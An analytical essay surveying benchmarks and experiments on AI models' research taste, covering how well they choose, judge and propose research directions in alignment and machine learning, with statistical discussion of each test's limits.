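Hamming anticipated the objection about luck and replied that scientists such as Einstein had succeeded too often for luck to explain it. This argument is stronger than any single success story, and is essentially the argument for a lasting Q. Simkin's reply, that an early success can make later ones more likely, applies to it too. Hamming and Alon were also both good at carrying out their ideas, so neither could separate that ability from the ability to choose good ones.

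### A low bar and a poor measuring stick

These results make automation look easier in one respect, since a machine doesn't have to be very accurate to match one grant reviewer. It may need even less accuracy to match a reviewer in alignment, where experienced safety researchers barely agree on which of two proposals is better. But a machine that only matches people will also make many bad choices, and that may not be good enough where a mistake is dangerous.

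Unreliable judgements are also worse training data. With enough examples, a model can average out the raters' random errors and may then judge better than any individual rater, but it can't average out errors the raters share. Training on citations has the same problem.

Researchers could show that a machine predicts the shared part of human judgement better than people do. The average scores of the two NeurIPS committees in 2021 had a correlation of 0.59, so a perfect predictor of what the committees had in common would have a correlation of about 0.77 with either committee's scores. A machine that reached 0.7 would predict one committee's scores better than the other committee did, though it might still only be very good at predicting which papers reviewers like.

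Measuring choices by their results avoids this problem but takes a lot of data. In the Sinatra model, a random paper by a physicist one standard deviation above average in Q gets more citations than a random paper by an average physicist only about 63% of the time. If a machine had an advantage of that size over people, researchers would need about 110 pairs of projects to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance, and they would have to wait ten years for the citations. Agents can run that many comparisons in days for tactical choices, such as which training method to try next. But to test strategic choices in alignment, a laboratory would have to fund over 200 projects, half recommended by the machine and half by people, and it would have to make many more such choices before the results came in.

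## How well models judge research directions

Since people choose research ideas only moderately well, a model might match them without being very good. Testing this requires a standard for which choice was right, but nobody knows how most untried projects would have turned out. Researchers have therefore compared models' choices with experts' preferences, the later course of a project, the plans of a paper's authors, and citations. Models do much better by some of these standards than by others.

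### Ten researchers and 135 safety proposals

The test most directly relevant to alignment is TASTE, which Baig and colleagues built in the Anthropic Fellows Program. They began with 93 project proposals by full-time safety researchers and had Claude Opus 4.6 infer questions that could have prompted them. One question was what research would help when defences against prompt injection do well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of mostly automatic selection left three proposals for each of 45 questions, or 135 in total.

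Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher). Four of them read each proposal. They first worked alone, with 90 minutes for 15 proposals, then spent an hour discussing their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the other pair, who had taken no part in that researcher's discussion.

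| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Discussion increased agreement among the researchers only where a researcher was strongly confident, which was the case for less than a fifth of the judgements. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, so the conversation itself, and not just pooling two opinions, may have contributed to the 68%. But the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons, and the rise from 59% could easily be chance.

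For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident about both after discussion. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals. They estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of these preferences. Often no outside researcher had read both proposals in a pair, so the estimate compares scores from different people. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where an outside researcher had read both.

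Three researchers supplied 79 of the 92 preferences, and one of them supplied 38. A high score on TASTE therefore mostly means agreeing with the confident opinions of three people, though their colleagues usually shared those opinions.

### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model released in June 2026, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

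| Main cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
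| Other reasons | 19% |

Some disagreements come from misreadings, confusing text or gaps in knowledge of the literature, which are fairly easy to fix with more time and better writing. The two largest causes of disagreement are harder to remove. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a simple project that would check whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces, because it was a natural first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another proposal. Each understood the other's reasons, but neither changed their ranking.

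More evidence might eventually settle what to expect from a technique, but not how much novelty is worth, so even if a model got every fact right, its judgment would still have to differ from that of one of these two researchers.

### Nineteen models close to chance

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, showing each pair of proposals in both orders and averaging the results. In the standard version, a model predicted which proposal a particular researcher had scored higher. In another version, it gave its own judgement. Both versions included the instructions the researchers had received.

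| Model | Predicting the researcher | Own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 45% |

Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, which is too wide to rank the models. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the chance of at least one reaching 60% would be about one half, and their scores would have had a standard deviation of 5.2 points. The actual standard deviation in the standard version was 5.1 points. Newer models did hardly any better, averaging 53% for the 13 released since May 2026 and 50% for the six released before then. The newest model tested came out in July 2026, so the results don't cover the strongest models now available.

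The evidence that Fable 5 has some skill is better. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. It was the only model that improved in both settings. Haiku 4.5's 62% is weaker evidence of skill, because the small, older model's score fell to 53% when Baig and colleagues removed the four most frequent proposals, while Opus 5's stayed at 62%.

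The gap between Fable 5's 60% and the researchers' 77% probably exaggerates the researchers' advantage. The researchers, unlike the models, had discussed the proposals, and the benchmark contains the kinds of pairs on which researchers tend to agree. The same researchers agreed barely more often than chance in the unfiltered judgements they made alone. The comparison suggests that models predict researchers' considered and confident preferences worse than other researchers do.

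Noise in the researchers' preferences doesn't fully explain the models' poor scores either. On the 63 pairs where most of the outside researchers agreed with the recorded preference, Fable 5 matched it only 64% of the time and Kimi K3 only 57%.

### What the models weighed wrongly

Some models' judgments depended heavily on the order of the proposals. Swapping the proposals changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated probabilities by an average of 24 percentage points, compared with 4 for Fable 5. Models whose probabilities shifted more tended to be less accurate.

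Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Their instructions were to judge the projects on their merits, because all the proposals answered their questions well enough. But when two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications depended mainly on which one answered it better, compared with 5% when the questions differed.

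On the 18 pairs that shared a question, the 19 models matched researchers' preferences only 33% of the time on average, well below chance, while researchers agreed on 82%. Hiding the question removed a bias and raised the models' average to 47%, but that was still no better than chance.

A more interesting failure concerns importance and novelty. Baig and colleagues asked five models to compare the proposals in each pair on importance, novelty and tractability. They then correlated these ratings with both the models' and the researchers' preferences.

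| Model's rating | Correlation with its own preference | Correlation with researchers' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

The models mostly chose the project they rated as more important, but those ratings barely predicted which project researchers chose. The models' novelty ratings predicted researchers' choices much better, but the models made almost no use of them when choosing. Models and researchers both leaned towards projects that the models rated as harder to complete, so tractability does not explain the disagreement.

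If novelty ratings are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.4 means that choosing the proposal rated more novel would match the researchers' choice about 67% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.8, which had the highest correlation, this rule would match about 72% of the time, compared with the model's actual score of 55%. These estimates are probably too high, because Baig and colleagues found the correlations in the same 92 pairs that the rule would be predicting. Still, the models seem to have detected something that mattered to researchers but given it no weight in their choices, which should be easier to correct than an inability to detect it.

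It isn't clear why the importance ratings did so badly. Perhaps the model that wrote every proposal made them all sound important, and other models took this at face value. The researchers may also have cared too much about novelty, in which case the models were right to ignore it.

Showing models examples of the researchers' past judgements helped some models and hurt others. Kimi K3's score rose from 59% to 66%, the best in any of these conditions, while Opus 5's fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations suggest that they often picked up crude rules from the examples, such as that one researcher rarely gives high scores and dislikes projects built on synthetic data.

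### The next step in a research session

Models look considerably better at choosing what to do next within a project. Anthropic tested this on 129 detours, each of which had led a researcher's session astray before it recovered. The sessions involved open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. A Claude judge preferred the best model's next step to the researcher's at 64% of the detours in April 2026, up from 51% in November 2025. The models read each session only up to the detour, but the judge could also see how it had ended.

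Because Anthropic deliberately selected human mistakes, a score above 50% doesn't mean a model has better judgement than a researcher. Suppose the two are equally good and the quality of their steps is unrelated. If the test included only the worse half of the researcher's steps, the model's step would be better 75% of the time.

Anthropic's second set of moments, when the researcher's move was strong, allows a rough correction. If models and researchers were equally good and the two sets were equally extreme, the models' success rates on the two sets should add up to 100%. Models had the better step only about 20% of the time in the second set, which brings the total to about 84%. This suggests the models were somewhat worse than the researchers, though part of the shortfall may come from suggestions that were as good as the researcher's and so didn't count as better.

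Hindsight clearly helps the judge assess the researcher's step, because it can use what happened instead of guessing. But nobody carried out the model's step, so only the researcher's flaws had come to light. This probably favoured the models, since research ideas tend to look better before anyone tries them, as the Stanford studies of human and model ideas found. A Claude judge may also rate suggestions higher when they resemble its own.

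These biases should affect old and new models about equally, so the rise from 51% to 64% is more trustworthy than either figure alone. With 129 moments, a rise of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence is borderline.

TasteVal scores tactical taste by results, so it doesn't need a judge. Jaffe and Sherburn define a researcher's taste by how much experimental compute they need to reach a given score, so someone who needs half as much as an expert has twice the expert's taste. Across 20 models released since 2023, taste measured this way doubled about every 14 months until December 2025. Since then it has doubled about every 3.0 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.0. If that pace lasted a year, taste would rise 16-fold, with the confidence interval implying a range from 5-fold to over 100-fold. The recent trend covers less than a year and only eight tasks,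 so it may well not last. But both TasteVal and Anthropic's test show that models' tactical choices have improved quickly since late 2025, while TASTE shows no clear improvement over much the same period.

### Directions that authors recommended

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), from the research lab Lossfunk, tests a decision that lies between choosing a next step and choosing a new project. Trehan and Chopra collected 19 recent machine learning papers that recommended further work. A model read the project's goal, hypotheses and main results, then chose between one of the paper's recommendations and a rival taken from a similar paper. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rewritten both in the same style and checked that the rival was plausible.

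The eight models judged 80 pairs, each shown in both orders. They chose the authors' direction both times in 45.0% (Llama 4 Maverick) to 67.5% (Gemini 3 Pro) of pairs, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. They chose the rival both times in 15.0% to 36.2% of pairs, and in the rest their choice changed with the order.

Trehan and Chopra also ran a small pilot with ten people, who made 95 choices on 23 of the pairs and picked the authors' direction 61.1% of the time. Each person saw a pair in only one order, so guessing would give 50%, and the result can't be set beside the models' percentages directly. A simple conversion makes them comparable. A model that changes its answer with the order picks the authors' direction exactly once in two tries, so its average success rate is

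share of pairs matched in both orders + ½ × share of pairs with changed answers

This gives 55% for Llama 4 Maverick and 76% for Gemini 3 Pro, with the other six models in between. So the models did about as well as these participants or somewhat better, though on a larger set of pairs. The comparison was not demanding, since the participants had a median of three years' experience in machine learning and most had only a bachelor's degree.

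A more serious problem with the test is that a program could have beaten every model without judging the research directions. In 80% of the pairs, the authors' direction was closer in wording and topic to the project description, so a program that always chose the closer option would have matched the authors 80% of the time.

Trehan and Chopra also stress that the authors' direction is not necessarily the better one. One of their pairs concerns the system that Si and colleagues built to implement research ideas automatically. Training improved the average idea but not the best ones, so Claude Opus 4.5 chose to work on the training objective. Si and colleagues had instead recommended improving the agent that carries out the ideas, so that it could handle more complex ones. Both choices are sensible, but the test counts the model's as a disagreement.

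The models often disagreed with the authors in the same way. At least four of the eight consistently chose the rival in 24 of the 80 pairs, and all eight did in three. In some of these cases, they preferred testing a method at larger scale or in more settings over extending or applying it. Trehan and Chopra didn't count how often each kind of option was available, so they don't treat this as a general preference.

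### Predicting which papers get cited

*TastyBench*, which Parv Mahajan and two co-authors published in December 2025, used citations to test strategic taste. It ranked 38 papers from early 2024, all on using reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning, by how quickly they gathered citations in their first 15 months. A model read one-paragraph summaries of the papers' ideas, without the results, and repeatedly chose which of two projects to pursue. The researchers then measured the correlation between the ranking produced by these choices and the citation ranking.

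Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly. Asking them directly to predict citations didn't help, and longer summaries of the methods helped only a little. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could read the papers' full introductions and methods, which often discuss the results, its correlation rose to 0.525.

By contrast, GPT-5.4 Thinking chose the more cited of two papers 81.6% of the time in a test by Tong and colleagues. Differences between the tests may explain the gap. Tong and colleagues used only pairs with a clear difference in citations, while TastyBench's papers were all on the same narrow topic and all had at least 20 citations. The models in Tong and colleagues' test also read the papers' abstracts, which often report how well a method worked. With only 38 papers, TastyBench couldn't reliably distinguish a correlation below about 0.3 from zero, so it may have missed a modest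 ability in its models.

Mahajan and co-authors doubt their own measure. How quickly a paper is cited may reflect its authors' prestige or access to computing power. All the papers reported successful work, so the test can't show whether a model recognises an idea that will fail. The study also didn't test humans, who might do just as badly. The researchers conclude only that the models lacked superhuman taste, not that their taste was worse than human.

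### Judging arguments instead of projects

Strategic choices in alignment depend heavily on arguments that no experiment can yet settle. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question conceptual if it has no accessible correct answer and no accepted method for finding one, but people can make progress by debating it. They propose testing how well models judge the arguments instead of the conclusions. For example, people may never agree whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory, but they can agree that an objection about infinite populations is nearly irrelevant to someone who defends the theory only for finite ones.

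Each item in the dataset pairs a short text defending a position with a critique of it. Experts rate the critique on several criteria, including how central its target is to the position, how much damage the critique does, and whether its claims are correct, and then give it an overall score. Four raters gave a critique of an argument for approval voting overall scores between 0.27 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

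One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection is mistaken because a statement about what someone believes is factual. The three raters scored the critique's strength between 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 scored it 0.9 and judged that it effectively refuted the argument. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought.

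Models have improved at this since. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combined three benchmarks into one score:

Index = 0.6 × arguments + 0.2 × consistency + 0.2 × decision theory

The first component uses an enlarged version of the dataset, with 1,461 critiques. According to Epoch AI, its score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The second checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent, for example that it never considers "A and B" more probable than A alone. The third consists of 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which someone can predict the model's behaviour or the model interacts with copies of itself. Epoch AI notes that Fable 5 answered 98% of these correctly, where guessing would give 40%.

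Because the experts' ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues expect a perfect judge to score about 85 on arguments. This implies a ceiling of about 91 for the index (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect the argument scores to start levelling off near their ceiling in about a year.

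Opus 5 leads at judging arguments but scored only 51% on TASTE's standard version. These results are compatible because judging an argument avoids the main causes of disagreement between the safety researchers. A rater doesn't have to forecast whether a technique will generalise, and a detailed rubric reduces the need to weigh different kinds of strengths against one another. Forecasting and weighing strengths are both central to choosing a project. A model that judges arguments well could still help with that choice, for instance by identifying a proposal that rests on a confusion.

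The argument scores also depend heavily on one person, since Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques. Several raters checked a subset of about 50 and discussed them for seven to eight hours in total. In the 2025 version, the team's own long critiques were nearly always strong and model-written ones were disproportionately weak, so a model could score well partly by recognising who wrote each critique.

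### Choices inside a project and between projects

Overall, models look better at choosing the next step in a project than at choosing between projects.

| Test | Choice | Standard | Best model's result | People's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Experiments on a set problem | Score for a given amount of compute | Less than half the experts' compute | Experts set the baseline |
| Anthropic's next-step test | Next step in a session | Claude judge with hindsight | Better at 64% of detours | Chose the detours |
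| Trehan and Chopra | Next direction for a project | Authors' recommendation | 76%, averaged over both orders | 61% |
| TASTE | One of two safety projects | A confident researcher's preference | 60% | 77% |
| TastyBench | One of two published ideas | Speed of citation | Weak correlation | Not tested |

The pattern fits what Hall and Myers found in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar but mostly failed to pick better questions. It also makes sense, because someone choosing a next step can draw on all the results so far, whereas someone judging a proposal for a new project has only a page of text about work nobody has done. Developers can also train models on tasks where a better experiment leads to a better score, but they have no comparable feedback on which projects were worth starting.

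However, the tests differ in how they determine the right answer, as well as in the kind of choice. The models did best where an experiment or a later event determined the answer, and worst where opinion or citations did. Some of their apparent weakness at choosing projects may therefore come from noise in those opinions and citations.

TASTE alone does not support the idea that strategic choices are harder for models. Choosing between proposals for different questions is closer to a strategic decision than choosing between two approaches to the same question, yet Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs with different questions and 31% on the 18 pairs that shared a question. Its score on the pairs with different questions was not far below the 76% they estimate for researchers on the same kind of pair. The models' overemphasis on the question probably explains why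 Fable 5 did better on the more strategic choices.

A cleaner test would apply one standard to a model's choice of problem and its choice of next experiment. For example, researchers could rate both within the same completed project, without knowing which choices were the model's.

### Taste or conformity

TASTE and the Lossfunk test reward a model for choosing what particular people chose. That is useful if the aim is to save those people time. Baig and colleagues suggest that a model that predicted researchers' judgements well could stand in for their feedback, for instance by sorting thousands of proposals before anyone reads them. But such a model would repeat the researchers' mistakes, and a model with better judgement would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them.

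A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Let a be the probability that a researcher prefers the better of two proposals. If researchers make their mistakes independently, two of them agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

If researchers make errors independently, they must prefer the better proposal about 87% of the time to agree 77% of the time, so a flawless judge would score about 87% on TASTE. But the researchers may also agree because they share a preference that has little to do with quality, such as for novelty. They could then agree 77% of the time while preferring the better proposal only 60% of the time, and a flawless judge would score 60%, the same as Fable 5.

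Fable 5 is not a flawless judge. Its answers change depending on whether it can see a question it was told to disregard, which is a fault regardless of who is right about the proposals. The Lossfunk results are also evidence against the idea that models knowingly disagree with the experts. If they did, their answers should change when they are asked to predict what the authors would choose. When Trehan and Chopra asked for this prediction, the models kept 73% of their consistent disagreements and switched to the authors' direction in only 7%. The models seem mostly to have misjudged what the authors wanted.

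As models improve, it will become harder to tell whether their disagreements with experts are mistakes or insights. The most informative test cases would be ones where most experts preferred one option but the other turned out better, because a model that has only learned to agree with experts would get these wrong. Past projects could supply such cases if the model's training data ended before the results came out. Work on predicting experimental outcomes has already produced some of the data.

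The direct way to check judgments of the TASTE proposals would be to carry the proposals out. Each is a four-month project for two fellows with a computing budget of at least $15,000 a month, so all 50 would take about 33 person-years and at least $3 million in computing. Agents could now do much of that work for less. The finished projects would show which proposals were feasible and which produced clear results. Someone would still have to judge which results mattered for making advanced AI safe, and the models' ratings matched the researchers' choices least on importance.

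## How good the research ideas that models propose are

A model that judges research ideas badly could still propose good ones. It might write one excellent proposal among a hundred weak ones and be unable to tell which it is. Another model could recognise an excellent idea but never come up with one, because its own suggestions all follow the same few patterns.

The idea that someone finally pursues depends on both abilities. Suppose a source writes n proposals with average quality μ and standard deviation σ, and someone whose judgement has correlation r with true quality picks the best-looking one. Extending the earlier search calculation, its expected quality is

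μ + r × σ × m(n)

where m(100) is 2.51. Set the scale so that human proposals have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a model's proposals are one standard deviation worse on average but vary as much, picking from 100 of them with r = 0.5 gives −1 + 0.5 × 2.51, or about 0.25, slightly better than the average human proposal. If they vary only 60% as much, the result falls to −0.25. Tests of model-written ideas often mix average quality, variety and selection, so it matters how much choosing people did in each.

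### Proposals compared with a year of human research

The largest test is *IdeaTaste*, published in November 2026. The researchers collected the literature up to the end of 2025 in four fields: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (which learn to predict how an environment will change) and automated research. Agents running on six models searched this literature and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers compared these unfiltered proposals with 11,566 papers that people in the same fields released between January and August 2026.

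The researchers scored citations and ideas separately. For citations, they paired each proposal with the human paper whose reference list overlapped most with its own. If two documents cite 20 papers each and have five in common, they cite 35 different papers between them, so the overlap is 5/35, or 14%. They also did this in reverse, finding the closest proposal for each human paper, so that agents could not score well by covering only one part of a field.

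To compare ideas, a language model summarised every abstract in five parts: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model compared each human paper with the five most similar proposals and recorded which parts of the paper matched at least one proposal. Rarer matches count for more, because each part is weighted by −log₂ p, where p is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that part. Among papers on machine learning systems, 28% share a problem with another paper but only 4% share an approach, so matching an approach counts about two and a half times as much as matching a problem.

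Even human papers resemble one another only loosely by these measures, with average scores of about 19% on citations and 12% on ideas. The proposals scored about 5% on citations and 2% on ideas, or 26% and 18% of the human averages.

The proposals matched human papers far more often on problems and motivations than on approaches and plans. *IdeaTaste* concludes that models have more trouble turning the directions a field pursues into concrete approaches than finding those directions. But human papers also match one another more often on problems than on approaches. The table shows the published results for two of the models, averaged over the four fields and the four ways of prompting the agents.

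| Part of the idea | Matched by other human papers | Matched by Llama 4 Scout | Matched by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 24.3% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Motivation | 35.9% | 12.1% | 2.7% |
| Approach | 5.0% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Research plan | 5.0% | 1.1% | 0.04% |

Llama scores between 23% and 34% of the human level throughout, so it isn't especially weak on approaches. DeepSeek fits the conclusion better, because it falls from 8% of the human level on problems to 5% on approaches and 1% on plans.

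The agents also needed help finding research directions. The researchers labelled DeepSeek's proposals on automated research, and the human papers, by the tasks they addressed. When agents were assigned topics and could read one another's earlier proposals, they covered tasks that accounted for 94% of the labels on human papers. When they chose freely, they covered only 50%, and ten tasks made up 94% of their own labels, compared with 44% of the labels on human papers. Much of their apparent skill at finding directions therefore came from the assigned topics, and without them the agents showed weak strategic taste as well as weak tactical taste.

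### Weak models, missing news and the meaning of a match

The six models were mostly small or cheap. Two of them, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5, date from 2025, and the newer ones include Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen. None was the strongest model from a leading developer, so the results are weak evidence of what the best current models would propose.

A high matching score seems to be a poor guide to which model proposes better research. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models, yet expert reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 46.9, close to the 49.5 they gave human papers, although it matched far fewer ideas. Perhaps vague proposals are easier to match. Each rating is based on only 16 proposals, but the gap between these two models is large.

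The comparison also favours people in some ways. People writing papers in 2026 could respond to work released that year, which was missing from the agents' frozen literature. Research groups often publish several related papers, which raises the human level. Because the conditions differed, *IdeaTaste* treats the human level as a reference line rather than a competing score.

One of its checks suggests that the agents' main problem was not a lack of information about 2026. If it had been, they should have matched papers from January to March better than papers from April to August, because most ideas in the earlier papers must date from before 2026. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did about equally well on both groups, relative to the human level for each period. Its training data ran to March 2026, so it might also have memorized some of the earlier papers, but this evidently didn't help much either.

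The comparison may also be unfair because each human paper had thousands of others to match, while most groups of agents wrote only 300 proposals. But when the researchers had two models write as many proposals as there were human papers, up to 17 times more, the models' scores rose only slightly.

Resembling a research community may not count as taste, because a field can spend a year on fashionable but unimportant work, and the best proposal may be one that nobody else thought of. *IdeaTaste* says it measures agreement with what researchers chose to do, without assuming they chose well. To find out whether the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, the study had 11 reviewers rate 96 proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which were which.

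Unmatched proposals did worst, but only slightly, with an overall rating of 37.9 compared with 39.2 for matched proposals. The difference in expected success was larger (46.6 compared with 54.2), but still less than a third of one step on the reviewers' five-step scale, and with 48 proposals in each group it could be chance. The ratings don't suggest that unmatched proposals were unusually good on average, though an average could easily obscure a few good ones.

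The 20-point gap in expected success between proposals and human papers, mentioned earlier, is larger, but that comparison has two flaws. Reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals were AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, so the blinding mostly failed. They also read each document's abstract, and a finished paper's abstract usually reports that the method worked, which makes it much easier to expect success.

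### Plausible ideas from a narrow range

Stronger models also propose a narrower range of ideas than people do. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) started from 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it and asked nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to propose a new idea from them. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then classified every idea by the kind of gap it addressed and the method it used.

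Only 12% of the human ideas started from a need to connect separate pieces of work, compared with 47% to 64% of the ideas from each model. Synthesis was the main method in 5% of the human ideas and 23% to 39% of the models' ideas. Even for the closest model, 35% of the ideas would have to start from a different kind of gap to match the human distribution (a total variation distance of 0.35).

The models' ideas often looked good one at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas averaged 2.60 on a scale from 0 to 3 for how precisely an idea identifies an obstacle, and the human papers averaged 2.56. A reviewer might see nothing wrong with a single proposal from Sonnet, and notice the repetition only after reading dozens.

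The task probably explains part of the difference. The models had instructions to look for gaps across the papers they were given, which encourages ideas that connect those papers. The human authors had no such instructions, and they knew far more than a handful of abstracts. But agents in *IdeaTaste* could search a whole literature and still repeated one another more than people did, and parallel agents in Anthropic's experiments also converged on a few methods. By the formula above, people gain less from choosing among many proposals when the proposals vary less.

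### Two entries in a real selection

In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two model-written proposals in the selection of AI safety projects for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. The competing proposals came from researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. The people ranking the proposals did not know that a model had written any of them.

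Of the two proposals written by a model, one ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last. Nobody noticed that a model had written them, but nobody had been told to look for this.

By then, the team had narrowed the model's 40 proposals to two. One member read them all and chose three, and two others picked the final two. The team also reformatted them and made small style changes. The result therefore describes the model's best 5%, as judged by three safety researchers. If their judgement correlated at 0.5 with true quality, the two entries would be about one standard deviation better than the model's average proposal.

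Two entries are too few to show whether the model's selected proposals were worse than the human ones. If all 74 proposals had been equally good and ranked at random, two of them would have had an average rank this low about 13% of the time. The ranking was probably noisy, since reviewers spent at most 30 minutes on each proposal. Baig and colleagues conclude from the trial and other feedback that, with some effort and human selection, models can produce proposals that researchers consider comparable to human ones in a short review. They attribute this partly to the models' ability and partly to the limits of a short review.

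They also had safety researchers compare human-written proposals with proposals from the more elaborate system that later supplied their TASTE benchmark. Each side won about half the time. The elaborate system also won about half of its comparisons with Claude Opus 4.6 without the extra brainstorming and filtering steps.

Baig and colleagues distrust both results because the reviewers agreed with one another only about half the time. If the reviewers erred independently, the earlier formula implies that each picked the better proposal only about half the time, as they would by choosing at random. Random choices would produce an even result however good or bad the proposals were, so an even result is no evidence that the two sides were equal.

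The comparisons had other weaknesses. The reviewers couldn't discuss their choices or say how confident they were, both of which later helped to identify more reliable judgements. To hide whether a proposal came from a human or the model, the team paraphrased the human proposals and required a similar style from both sides, which may have ruled out some kinds of ideas and favoured the model. Removing the pairs most likely to be affected made no difference, but the reviews were so noisy that they probably wouldn't have shown one even if the model had been favoured.

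Even if reviewers reliably preferred models' ideas, that would be weak evidence of how the projects would turn out. In the Stanford studies described earlier, model-written ideas lost their lead once researchers carried them out.

### Predicting the experiments missing from a paper

Models may be better at proposing the next experiments in a project that already has a result. An experiment in July 2026 tested this with four alignment papers from the same year. Claude Opus 4.8 reduced each paper to its main finding, and seven models, including Opus, then tried to predict the missing experiments, such as controls and tests on other kinds of data. Opus compared the proposals with the 36 experiments in the papers and accepted a proposal only if it varied the same factor or built the same control as one of them.

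With 64 proposals per paper, GPT-5.5 recovered an average of 21 of the 36 experiments and Claude Fable 5 recovered about 16. An experiment counted as recovered if any of the 64 proposals matched it, which has the same effect as a perfect selector. A real laboratory would have to run all 64 experiments or choose among them.

The results with only four proposals per paper are therefore more informative. GPT-5.5 recovered an average of 6.7 experiments from 16 proposals, and Fable 5 recovered 6.5. Since each proposal could match at most one experiment, at least 40% of each model's proposals matched experiments that the authors had thought worth running. This is much better than the result in *IdeaTaste*, where almost no research plans matched. The difference makes sense, because there are certain obvious checks to run after a surprising finding, but thousands of possible projects in a whole field.

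The number of missing experiments recovered depended more on the paper than on the model. Between them, the models recovered all eight from one paper but only two of seven from another. The five they missed all concerned a training technique not mentioned in the main finding. Given one result about that technique as a hint, three of the models sometimes proposed the most closely related experiment, but none recovered the two deepest ones in 35 attempts. The authors had connected their finding to a different line of research, which takes more than listing the usual controls. However, models got no credit for proposing other good extensions, and several of the unmatched proposals looked reasonable.

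The experiment's original report claimed that two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had memorised one of the papers. A critic pointed out that this was impossible for Haiku, which came out in October 2025, before the paper. The test had asked models whether they recognised the text, and the two had apparently answered yes about a text they had never read. In a second test, no model could name any of that paper's authors, and the experimenter agreed that memorisation was unlikely.

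The mistake hardly weakens the main results, since memory would have raised the scores, so it can't explain why models missed so many experiments. The small sample is a bigger problem. Four papers and four runs per condition are too few to rank the models, and Sonnet 4.6 may have matched or beaten the newer Fable 5 on every paper by chance.

### Machine-written papers in peer review

Some systems propose ideas and also write complete papers, which ordinary reviewers then assess. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes the best known of these, the AI Scientist. The system proposes ideas, discards any that closely resemble published work, runs experiments and writes the paper. In 2025, with the organisers' permission, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.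 The reviewers knew that some submissions were machine-written but not which ones.

One of the system's three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance. The organisers said it would very probably have been accepted if the team had not withdrawn it, as planned from the start. The other two fell short. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and at that rate three average human papers would get at most one acceptance about 22% of the time. The team judged none of the three good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions, and lists "naive or underdeveloped ideas" among the system's common failures.

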